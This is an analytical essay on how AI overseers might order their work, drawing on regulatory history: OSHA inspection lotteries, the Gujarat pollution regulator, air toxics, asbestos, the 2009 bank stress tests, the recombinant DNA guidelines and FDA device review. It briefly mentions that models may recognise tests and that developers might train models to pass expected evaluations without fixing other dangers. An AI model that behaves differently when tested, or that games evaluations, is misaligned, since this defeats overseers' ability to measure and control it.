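Auditors of hiring software compare the shares of applicants it selects from different groups. Since 1978, American regulators have, as a rule of thumb, treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a sign of possible discrimination. If a program selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Two auditors with the same records will get the same ratio, and it is closely tied to harm because it is calculated from the program's decisions to select or reject people.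 New York City's bias-audit law relies on the same kind of ratio.

With only 100 men and 100 women, even an unbiased program would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. An auditor also cannot tell from the ratio whether the rejected women were as well qualified, and cannot calculate it for older or disabled applicants if nobody recorded age or disability. General tests of a model cannot replace an audit of the hiring tool either. About 96% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues counted come from one benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western perspective and does not involve selecting real applicants.

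Face recognition errors can be measured even more reliably, because testers know who is in each photograph. They count how often an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others. A vendor would find it hard to dispute these error rates, but the tests don't measure what happens afterwards, such as whether a police officer treats a match from a blurred image as proof.

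### Whether tractability is fixed

The table gives rough ratings. The severity column reflects worst cases and, like the Delphi experts' rankings, puts weapons and other dangerous capabilities near the top.

| Risk | Severity | Measurement maturity | Main obstacle to better tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High | Fairly high | Realistic defenders, and new ranges as old ones saturate |
| Biological weapons | Extreme | Low to medium | Nobody can safely test the whole process |
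| Loss of control | Extreme | Low | Models may recognise tests, and scores have no clear link to harm |
| Automated AI research | High, mostly indirect | Medium for checkable tasks, low for judgement | Access to company data |
| Manipulation | Medium to high | Low | Long-term effects, and no agreed line |
| Biased hiring | Medium | High | Missing data on applicants |
| Face recognition errors | Medium | Very high | Conditions of real use |

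The table describes the tests that people have chosen to build so far, and part of the pattern reflects which risks researchers paid attention to. This weakens the table as an argument for starting at the bottom. Prandi and colleagues think benchmarks concentrate on bias and misinformation because researchers worried about these before highly autonomous models existed. The dominance of BBQ also suggests that one team with a good design can supply most of a field's measurements.

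Money clearly helped in measuring cyberattack risk, where UK AISI could afford to commission a new cyber range each time models beat the last one. Once a range exists, it is cheap to run. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000 at the median cost. Money could also pay for larger biology trials with novices and longer studies of persuasion.

A legislature could improve the measurement of automated AI research more by giving an overseer the right to see the data than by doubling the overseer's budget. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, which would cost less than $200,000 at IFP's estimate of staff costs. The assessment was possible because Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, though it redacted some of the material.

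Nobody knows how much money would help with loss of control, because stopping models from recognising tests is an unsolved research problem. An overseer can still decide whether the research is worth trying by comparing it with the hiring audits in the earlier scheduling example, which end 0.75 units of monthly harm per month of work. Suppose loss of control causes 20 units of expected harm a month, and the team needs 6 months of research to find a valid test and then 20 months to bring the risk under control. If the research has a 50% chance of success, the team can expect to end 10 units of monthly harm for 16 months of work, or about 0.63 units per month of work, so the audits come first. The research would need a 90% chance of success to match the audits. If loss of control causes 200 units of harm a month, a chance of about 2.5% is enough.

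## Field experiments on where inspectors should go

The examples so far have used invented figures for how much harm an overseer's work prevents. Researchers have been able to measure this effect for a few older kinds of inspection because the inspectors chose some of their targets by lottery.

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries unless the factories are chosen by lottery. Inspectors often visit a factory because somebody has just been hurt there, so the factories they visit have worse records than the ones they skip. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that injuries also tend to fall after a sudden spike, whether or not an inspector comes. With a lottery, the inspected factories differ from the others only by chance, so a later gap in injuries is probably due to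 the inspections.

### The OSHA lottery

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that from 1999 to 2014 sent inspectors to workplaces with unusually many injuries.

Each year until 2011, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list had an average of 12.8 injuries causing time off or a change of duties per 100 full-time workers each year, compared with 2.3 for all private employers. Each local office then entered the number of workplaces it could visit, and OSHA's software drew that many at random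 from the office's primary list. Offices that finished the primary list went on to the secondary one. Johnson and colleagues analysed 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, including 6,977 that the software had picked at random.

On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (ones that keep somebody off work) over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

The 9% estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on a statistical correction. Workplaces picked by the lottery had only about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than the others, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. But OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces picked, and within four years it had inspected 28% of the others. The lottery therefore determined whether an inspection took place at only about half of the workplaces. A simple correction for this doubles the effect to about 7%, and the one Johnson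 and colleagues used gives 9%.

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the study, reports a weaker result of a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, from the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. It calls the evidence "highly suggestive but not yet strong" because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for inspections in the comparison group. At about $54,000 per serious injury, even 0.8 fewer injuries are worth about $43,000, compared with the roughly $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA.

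The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect, but cautions that this does not mean the inspections were useless. Its lottery covered 2,520 worksites. Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design* that problems in carrying out the trial left it too weak to detect an effect of useful size.

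An earlier study in California is consistent with the larger one. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the article behind Levine's testimony, compared 409 firms that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar firms that it had not. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, though the true effect on injuries could be as small as 2%. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales. They used workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury records, because an inspection can lead an employer to record injuries more fully, which makes a safer workplace look more dangerous.

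In the California study, the researchers did not know which firms had been entered in the draw but not selected, so they had to find comparable firms themselves. For this reason, a Department of Labor review rates the evidence as "moderate", and Levine was too generous in calling the study a randomised trial. Together, the two studies make it likely that inspections reduce injuries, by somewhere between a few percent and 10%.

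### Choosing by risk or by benefit

OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by risk, using injury rates from two years earlier. Johnson and colleagues asked how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented if OSHA had used other rules to choose workplaces.

The researchers trained one machine-learning model to measure risk, by predicting how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. They trained another to measure benefit, by predicting how far an inspection would reduce that number. The models used information such as past injuries, the size of the workforce, industry, location and earlier inspections. The researchers split the lottery data at random, trained the models on one half and used them to rank the workplaces in the other, so that no model was tested on workplaces it had learned from. Among the workplaces that a given rule would have chosen,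 they then compared those picked for inspection in the real lottery with those not picked. They repeated this 250 times with different splits.

The blog Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes these results from the study:

| Which workplaces OSHA inspects | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years earlier, with a lottery (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
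| Most injuries over several past years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Greatest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

The published abstract is slightly more cautious. It says that choosing inspection sites by benefit could have averted up to twice as many injuries, and choosing them by predicted injuries nearly as many. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade, compared with over $1 billion in Johnson and colleagues' 2019 working paper.

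Most of the improvement came from measuring risk better. A single year's injury rate is noisy, and a workplace that had one terrible year may already have fixed the problem. The alternative rules also seem to have used the number of injuries, whereas OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker. A small workshop can have a very high rate but few injuries to prevent. A workshop with 50 employees and 14 injuries per 100 workers has 7 injuries a year, while a warehouse with 1,000 employees and 8 injuries per 100 workers has 80. An inspection that prevents 9% of injuries would prevent fewer than one a year at the workshop and about seven at the warehouse.

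The near-tie between the last two rules is the result most relevant to whether an overseer should start with the highest risks or the most tractable ones. The benefit of an inspection is the number of injuries that would otherwise happen multiplied by the share that the inspection prevents. If that share is the same everywhere, inspections do the most good at the workplaces with the most injuries. Every inspection also takes roughly the same effort, so Smith's rule would give the same order. The risk-first and tractability-first orders then match, and an agency can rank by risk without estimating benefits.

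But the near-tie does not prove that the share is the same everywhere. Benefit is much harder to predict than risk, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. The model of risk explained about 70% of the variation in injuries, but the researchers could not test their model of benefit in the same way. In a check on the lists from 2007 to 2010, inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries did at least as well as inspecting those with the greatest predicted benefit. Some workplaces may respond far better than others in ways the model could not detect. The practical advice for OSHA is the same either way, but an overseer with good reason to think its work is far more effective against one risk than another should use that information.

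The comparison also covers only workplaces that OSHA had already listed as dangerous, so it provides no evidence about whether OSHA should inspect low-risk offices where managers are eager to cooperate.

Conversable Economist gives a different example, from American tax collection. When the Internal Revenue Service decides whom to audit, it puts a lot of weight on how easily it can prove wrongdoing. It therefore audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, although little money is at stake. If it audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, it might find nothing in nine cases and collect $500,000 in the tenth. Each of the easy audits achieves too little to count as tractable in the sense that matters. An AI overseer that chose the cases it was most likely to win could make the same mistake.

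For OSHA, simply ranking workplaces by their injuries over several years did nearly as well as machine learning, and the ranking is much easier to explain to an employer who asks why an inspector has come. OSHA has moved a little in this direction. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program*, the agency still selects workplaces by their recorded injury rates, but it now also looks for rates that have risen over three years.

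### Inspectors' own judgement in Gujarat

An agency can also let its inspectors decide where to go. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned half of 960 industrial plants to receive about twice as many inspections as usual. The regulator had to allocate the extra visits by lottery. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a plant was in.

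Doubling the inspections increased compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, which suggested that the extra inspections were going to the wrong plants.

Duflo and colleagues then modelled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. When the regulator made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, because the experiment randomised only the extra visits. But the experiment did show that those visits had a weak effect, which fits the model well.

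So the regulator's judgement was much better than chance, even though its information about pollution was poor and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. Discretion has dangers, as the private deals between customs officers and importers in Kenya and Pakistan suggest. In Gujarat, though, a rule removing discretion would have wasted most of the value of an inspection. The result is also a reason not to judge an overseer by how many inspections or evaluations it completes.

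An inspection was often only the start of a case. Duflo and colleagues describe one plant that the regulator inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, but the regulator found it inadequate after two more visits and ordered another closure in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator let it reopen in late June. Most cases were less eventful, which matters because finding a problem prevents little harm if the overseer rarely acts on it. At any given step, officials left the plant alone about 83% of the time, and a pollution reading over five times the legal limit lowered that share by only 12 to 18 percentage points.

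### How far the results carry over to AI

These experiments apply quite directly to biased hiring software. Many employers use similar programs that make decisions every day, and an auditor can calculate selection rates before and after a visit. An overseer could copy OSHA's design almost exactly by listing the employers with the worst selection-rate ratios, auditing a random sample of them, and comparing the audited employers with the others on the list a year later. It would then know how much its audits achieve, which hardly any AI overseer knows today.

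Nobody could run such an experiment on frontier models. The government's evaluation of OSHA's programme could not detect an effect with 2,520 worksites, and Brundage proposes auditing a few dozen AI companies at most. The harms are also far too rare. A workplace on OSHA's lists that lost the lottery still had almost five serious injuries a year, which gave researchers enough to count, whereas no AI-enabled epidemic has happened. An overseer could run small experiments on intermediate results, such as whether outside testing makes safeguards harder to break, but it would still have to guess how much a stronger safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

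Risk was a good guide to benefit at OSHA partly because inspectors went to workplaces with the same kind of harm and could recommend much the same remedies. Biological weapons and biased hiring involve different harms and need different remedies. As in the first example of the team of twenty, the larger risk should come first only if the harms differ by a larger factor than the shares of them that the work can remove, assuming that both jobs take equally long.

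That condition is more likely to hold among frontier developers. An overseer would use similar tests and remedies at each company, but some companies' models may be far more dangerous than others'. The OSHA result therefore supports Brundage's view that the 7th most capable company should come before the 70th more strongly than it supports putting frontier models ahead of hiring software.

Past harm is a poor guide to new dangers in workplace safety too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate misses firms whose hazards "have not yet caused grave harm" and firms that under-report, and sends inspectors to many that are fully compliant. All the OSHA targeting rules that did well relied heavily on injury records, and machine learning would not make up for a lack of them.

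The Gujarat regulator's measurements were more useful for this purpose because its inspectors could compare samples of a plant's air and water with a legal limit, without waiting for anyone nearby to fall ill. A cyber range similarly measures a model's ability to attack computer networks, but there is no legal limit to compare the result with.

Frontier developers may also react to oversight differently from the employers in OSHA's programme. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but the ones that were not inspected had no fewer injuries. The threat of a visit seems to have made little difference, perhaps because OSHA did not tell employers that they were on a list. The handful of frontier developers would know that an overseer was coming and roughly what it would test. They might fix problems in advance,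 which would make oversight more valuable than the OSHA figures suggest. Or they might train their models to do well on the expected tests without addressing other dangers.

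## Regulators that began with the gravest hazards

Researchers can test whether inspections work by choosing at random which sites to inspect, but nobody has randomly assigned regulators to start with the gravest hazards or the easiest ones. The evidence on that choice has to come from history. In four well-known American cases, a regulator started with some of the gravest hazards it faced. Two of these efforts stalled for years, and two worked fairly well.

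### Air toxics

In 1970, Congress created a separate programme for hazardous air pollutants, or air toxics, which can cause cancer and other serious illnesses. Congress had a short list of very dangerous substances in mind, and a Senate committee named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium. Rules for more common pollutants had to go through the states, but the EPA could regulate emissions of hazardous ones directly.

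The EPA regulated only seven air toxics in two decades. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), Graham blamed the law more than the politicians, since the programme had gone badly under all five of the EPA's administrators. The EPA could choose whether to list a pollutant as hazardous. Once it did, it had to propose emission limits within 180 days and finish them within about a year, and citizens could sue if it missed these deadlines. To take a pollutant off the list, the EPA had to show that it was "clearly" not hazardous, which is close to impossible.

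The limits also had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so the only safe level might be zero, and the law did not say that the agency could consider costs. According to Garrett and Winner's *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (1992), zero exposure would have put many major industries out of business. Listing a carcinogen could therefore commit the EPA to closing industries, which no administrator wanted to do.

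So the EPA studied pollutants instead of listing them. In 1977 it identified 37 priority candidates, which together may have caused between several hundred and several thousand cancers a year. For each one, its staff spent one to two years on a health assessment, and outside scientists took another three to six months to review it. By June 1983, the reviewers had approved two assessments. Congress had meant the EPA to act before the science was certain, but as Graham points out, the consequences of listing gave the agency strong reason to wait for proof.

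Poor data made delay easier. Many observers thought that air toxics mainly harmed factory workers, whom OSHA already protected. The first national inventory of toxic releases came out only in 1989, and EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* put emissions at more than 2.7 billion pounds a year. In 1987, a court ruled that the EPA did not have to demand zero emissions, but it still had to set a safe level without considering costs.

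Congress repaired the programme in 1990. It listed the 189 pollutants itself, so the EPA no longer had to prove that each was hazardous. It also told the EPA to regulate types of factory instead of single pollutants, and to base the limits on what the cleanest factories already did. In an industry with 50 existing plants, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average of the best six. New plants had to match the best similar plant. To set these limits, the EPA needed to know what plants emitted and what their equipment could do, but not how many people the emissions would kill.

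Within eight years of setting each standard, the EPA had to assess the remaining health risk and regulate again if the public still lacked an ample margin of safety. Congress also required rules for 40 types of source within two years and for all types within ten.

The repair greatly increased the EPA's output. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) found that the agency had issued 96 rules for large sources, covering 158 industries and an estimated 84,000 sites, though it finished four years late. The EPA expected its standards to cut emissions by nearly 1.5 million tons a year once in force, almost 15 times the reduction it had achieved in the previous two decades.

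Wider coverage took much longer. By 2006, the EPA had finished only 16 of 70 standards for small sources such as dry cleaners, although small sources and vehicles together produced most of the emissions. Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reports that the agency had met 12 of its 453 requirements on time and 202 late, and that another 89 were overdue. Senior officials told GAO that lawsuits over missed deadlines largely set their agenda. They believed they had dealt with the greatest risks first, but the agency had no reliable data on how much its rules had reduced risk.

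The danger of postponing the review of health risks was foreseeable. According to GAO's 1991 report *Air Pollution*, EPA scientists expected 25 to 40% of sources to pose significant risks of serious disease even after they met the new standards. In 2006, GAO did not expect the EPA to finish checking those risks before 2012.

The EPA did become competent at writing this kind of rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) counts final standards for over 230 types of pollution source. But coverage can shrink. In 2025, Congress repealed a rule that had kept some large polluters under the strictest standards even after they cut their emissions, and in 2026 the EPA repealed a rule on mercury and other toxics from power plants.

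An AI regulator could follow the 1990 law by requiring every frontier developer to match the best existing security and safeguards, without first proving how dangerous each model is. But for industries with fewer than 30 sources, the law uses the average of the best five, so if there are only five frontier developers, the standard would be the industry average. The method also works only if someone already has a good safeguard to copy, which may not be true for loss of control.

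### Asbestos

The dangers of asbestos were among the best documented of any chemical. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) cites low estimates of about 300,000 American deaths from asbestos over the twentieth century. When the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over chemicals already on the market, the agency chose asbestos as its test case, and a win would have shown that the law worked.

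The EPA announced its plans to regulate asbestos in 1979, reviewed over a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a phased ban on nearly all uses. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban. Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos was toxic. But the law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately, and a ban was the most burdensome option.

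The EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action. It had not assessed the steps in between because it believed that no exposure was safe. The court said it should have started with mild measures, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each step before moving to a harsher one. The legal burden of proof therefore rose with the strength of the remedy. This is a serious obstacle for a regulator that starts with the gravest hazards, because those are the ones it is most likely to want to ban.

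The court also objected to the EPA's numbers. The EPA estimated that the whole ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, but that banning asbestos pipe alone would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The agency replied that it had not counted lives saved after 2000. Judge Smith thought this made things worse, because a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk for more than thirty years after the EPA stopped counting.

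Nakayama (1992), in a law review note also titled *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation. The EPA's figures make this a reasonable view. Rothschild calculates that the 202 lives were worth about $330 million, somewhat less than the cost. But she argues from the EPA's archives that the agency could have justified the ban if it had counted more of the harm. Using data available in the mid-1980s and including deaths among the general public, she puts the benefits above $20 billion. That figure is also shaky, because the scientists who produced the estimates of public exposure had warned against treating them as definitive. Still, the EPA left out deaths it could have estimated, partly because its staff objected to putting a price on lives.

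Delay had also weakened the EPA's case. The White House budget office held up the rule for years because it wanted OSHA to deal with asbestos. OSHA then tightened its workplace limits and companies dropped several asbestos products, so the number of cancers left for the ban to prevent fell from over 2,000 in early proposals to 1,000 in 1986 and about 200 in 1989. Some of these changes helped workers, but by the time the rule reached a court, its benefits looked small for its cost.

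The EPA could have repaired its analysis and tried again. Its general counsel at the time favoured doing so, and Rothschild thinks the ruling left room for it. But the staff were demoralised, political appointees were unenthusiastic, and companies were already giving up asbestos. The head of the chemicals office later doubted that anyone would have agreed to work on another such rule. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until Congress changed it in 2016. In terms of the scheduling example, the spillover was negative, because the hard first task made the later ones less likely to happen. This is close to what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing.

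The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" test and barred the EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. In exchange, Democrats accepted wider limits on state chemical laws. In 2024, 45 years after its first announcement, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported.

That ban remains in force, but the court has not endorsed it. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed every challenge on November 19 because no challenger had shown standing to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the law to survive an appeal and notes that asbestos already in buildings and products remains unregulated.

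Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule had banned 40 of 53 uses. The court also threw out the EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). So it is still unclear whether the reform made bans much easier to defend.

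### The 2009 bank stress tests

In early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks would survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators decided to estimate how much each would lose if the recession got worse. They began with the 19 bank holding companies that had more than $100 billion in assets, because the failure of any of them could spread to other banks. Starting with these 19 was also efficient, because they held about two thirds of the assets in the American banking system.

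The regulators partly improvised their methods. They wrote a scenario in which unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and each bank estimated its own losses and income over two years. More than 150 examiners, economists and other staff then compared the banks' estimates with one another and with common ranges for losses on mortgages, credit cards and other loans. A bank that expected unusually low losses had to explain why.

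The regulators published results for each bank in May, about ten weeks after they began. The 19 banks could lose $600 billion in the bad scenario, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever private investors would not. Nine of the ten raised the money without new public funds, but GMAC, a car lender, needed more government help.

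The forecasts were not especially good. Unemployment in 2009 turned out higher than in the bad scenario. The tests still helped to restore confidence, though it is hard to say how much, since the economy was starting to recover and the government was supporting the banks in many other ways.

European regulators ran a similar test on 91 banks in 2010 and found a total capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. A few months later, the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The American tests were probably more credible because they used tougher assumptions and because the Treasury's promise allowed regulators to report a large shortfall without causing a panic.

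In 2010, Congress made stress tests a yearly requirement for large banks. The Federal Reserve began collecting detailed data on individual loans and built its own models, so it relied less on the banks' estimates. The tests covered 18 banks in 2013 and 30 in 2014, so it took about five years to widen coverage substantially.

The programme still had gaps. Congress raised the size threshold for testing in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 before its first test by the Federal Reserve. A test might not have caught the problem. The bank lost heavily because interest rates rose, but the severe scenarios of that period assumed low or falling rates. Regulators had become very good at testing for crises like the last one, and an AI overseer that begins with cyberattacks could develop a similar habit.

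The most important difference between the bank regulators of 2009 and a new AI overseer is that the bank regulators were new only to the test. Their examiners already had decades of experience, a legal right to see the banks' books, and long records of how often borrowers default. The case is good evidence that an established regulator can take on a grave risk with a rough new method, but much weaker evidence that a new regulator can.

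### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer or a new disease. In 1974, leading scientists called for a pause on certain experiments. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out principles for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

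The guidelines ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed. They prohibited a few, such as putting the gene for botulinum toxin into bacteria. The rest had to take place in one of four grades of laboratory, from an ordinary room where researchers followed careful working habits to a sealed facility with airlocks. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

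Nobody could measure the main danger, because no accident of this kind had ever happened. The ranking rested on guesses, such as the assumption that DNA from mammals was more hazardous than DNA from plants. But scientists could test some of the steps that would lead to a disaster, such as whether the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived in the human gut and whether it could turn into a strain that causes epidemics. In the best-known experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

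The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, exempting many experiments, and relaxed them again several times over the next few years. Most work with the standard strain soon needed only ordinary precautions. The changes were due partly to scientific evidence and partly to hard lobbying by biologists and competition from foreign laboratories.

The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills to extend them to everyone but passed none. Even so, the system built lasting expertise. Universities set up biosafety committees, which still review such work, and the NIH's advisory committee later examined the first proposals for human gene therapy, including one for a trial that began in 1990.

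The guidelines, often praised as a model for AI, show that a regulator can start strict and learn. But the danger proved much smaller than people had feared, so the guidelines never had to stop a catastrophe. Relaxing rules when the evidence is reassuring is easier than tightening them when it is alarming, and AI overseers may well have to tighten theirs.

### What separated the failures from the successes

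| | Who had to prove what | Access to data | Who was regulated | What a finding of danger led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air toxics before 1990 | The EPA, that a pollutant was hazardous and what level was safe | Poor, with no national inventory until 1989 | Thousands of plants | Strict limits within a year, possibly zero emissions |
| Asbestos in 1989 | The EPA, that no milder rule would do | Good on disease, weaker on public exposure | Makers of many products | A ban |
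| Bank stress tests | Each bank, that it could absorb heavy losses | Good, because examiners could demand it | 19 banks | A set amount of new capital |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, that an experiment could safely use weaker precautions | Fairly good, from published research and NIH experiments | Laboratories with NIH funding | A stricter grade of laboratory |

The burden of proof mattered largely because it determined who lost from delay. A chemical company could keep selling asbestos while the EPA gathered evidence, so it had a reason to prolong the argument. A geneticist could not run an experiment until the NIH was satisfied, and so had a reason to produce evidence quickly. Frontier developers would also have a reason to produce evidence quickly if they needed approval before releasing a model, but they would gain from delay if they could release it until an overseer proved it dangerous.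 But developers seeking approval also want the evidence to be reassuring, so the overseer needs some tests of its own.

The successful regulators could also impose measures short of a ban. A bank that did badly had to raise a particular sum, and a risky experiment had to move to a more secure laboratory. These measures were easier to justify on imperfect evidence, because a mistake would do less harm. A regulator with doubts about an AI model could similarly require stronger safeguards or a limited release.

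Because there were few banks, regulators could examine each one closely, and AI overseers have the same advantage with frontier developers. But American bank regulators could demand whatever they needed, while CAISI depends on developers to grant access voluntarily. AI overseers also have no obvious equivalent of the Treasury's promise, which gave bank regulators a way to fix the problem they found.

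Most of these conditions were favourable in both successes and unfavourable in both failures, so comparing the four cases cannot show which condition mattered most. The 1990 change in air toxics regulation is more informative, because the same agency faced much the same pollutants and factories before and after. Its output rose sharply once it no longer had to prove what level was safe before acting. The number of firms cannot explain the rise, though new deadlines and public anger over the 1989 inventory probably contributed.

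These failures are weaker evidence against starting with the gravest hazards than they appear. The EPA would have faced the same legal problem with any carcinogen it listed, however minor. Asbestos was already tractable in the sense that its harm could be measured, since few substances had a clearer link to disease. The ban failed because of the remedy the EPA chose and the way it counted costs and benefits. A regulator could make the same mistake with biased hiring software by trying to ban it outright under a similar law.

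Two successes in four cases don't mean that a risk-first order works half the time. People remember these cases because they were dramatic, and a different selection could easily contain four failures or four successes. Estimating a success rate would require a list of all the regulators that faced this choice, including those that began with easier cases and those nobody has written about.

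## Regulators that began with the easier cases

A regulator that begins with easier cases usually plans to address the harder ones later, and theories of policy sequencing predict that the early steps will help it do so. The record is mixed. The EU's carbon market moved to a stricter second stage after three years, as planned, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 43 years to settle how it would review some of the riskiest medical devices.

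### Medical devices

Since 1976, the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in class I, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves are in class III. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) describes two kinds of review before sale. Premarket approval requires the maker to show that a device is safe and effective, usually with data from patients. The lighter 510(k) review, named after a section of the law, only requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

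Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval. But doctors were already using many of them in 1976, so Congress let those types stay on sale, and let new devices equivalent to them use a lighter review, until the FDA either required premarket approval for each type or moved it to a lower class. The government intended this arrangement to be temporary. FDA's *515 Program Initiative* counts over 170 types that started out under it.

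In 1990, Congress told the FDA to classify the remaining types of medical devices by December 1995 and then set a schedule for requiring approvals. The FDA's 1994 plan covered 117 types but had no completion dates. When GAO later asked for a date, officials said only that they would act as resources and priorities permitted.

Cost was probably one reason. A 510(k) review cost the FDA about $18,200 in 2005, and a premarket approval review about $870,000. Between 2003 and 2007, companies submitted 342 class III devices for 510(k) review. Premarket approval reviews of all of them would have cost about $300 million instead of $6 million, although many companies would probably have withdrawn their devices rather than pay for clinical trials.

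The FDA also made the most progress on the types that mattered least. By October 2008 it had dealt with 98 of the 117 types, so the programme looked nearly complete if judged by the number of finished cases. But while it had settled 43 of the 44 types that doctors hardly used any more, it had settled only 11 of the 15 that it had identified as an unreasonably high risk to public health. Of the 53 types for which it now required premarket approval, 39 were in the little-used group.

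Two of the four unsettled high-risk types were artificial hips in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. In 2001, an expert panel advised the FDA to keep them in class III because too little was known to make them safe with lesser controls, according to FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016). But the FDA did not issue the order requiring approval, and between 2003 and 2007 it cleared 20 submissions for such hips through the lighter review.

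Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced what this meant for one hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing it at a high rate. The implant's chain of equivalence ran back through 95 earlier devices, and Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many such devices have never been assessed for safety. Small differences between successive versions can add up to a large difference between the newest device and the oldest.

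DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, many of them in countries where other regulators had also allowed the hips to be sold. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* reports that 7.5% of the hips in Britain needed replacing within three years, compared with a benchmark of about 1% a year.

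In February 2016, after almost forty years, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for premarket approval within 90 days or stop selling them. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*, the agency has approved none since, and none is legally on sale. GAO records that the FDA settled the last of the old device types in December 2019, after missing its own 2015 target.

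The FDA became quick at the lighter review, and by 2009 aimed to finish 90% of cases within 90 days. But reviewers learn little about whether a device is safe by comparing it with an older one. The FDA already knew how to do the harder review, having reviewed 217 original applications for premarket approval of other class III devices between 2003 and 2007. This is a problem for the tractability-first argument, because it shows that a regulator can leave hard cases waiting even when it knows how to handle them.

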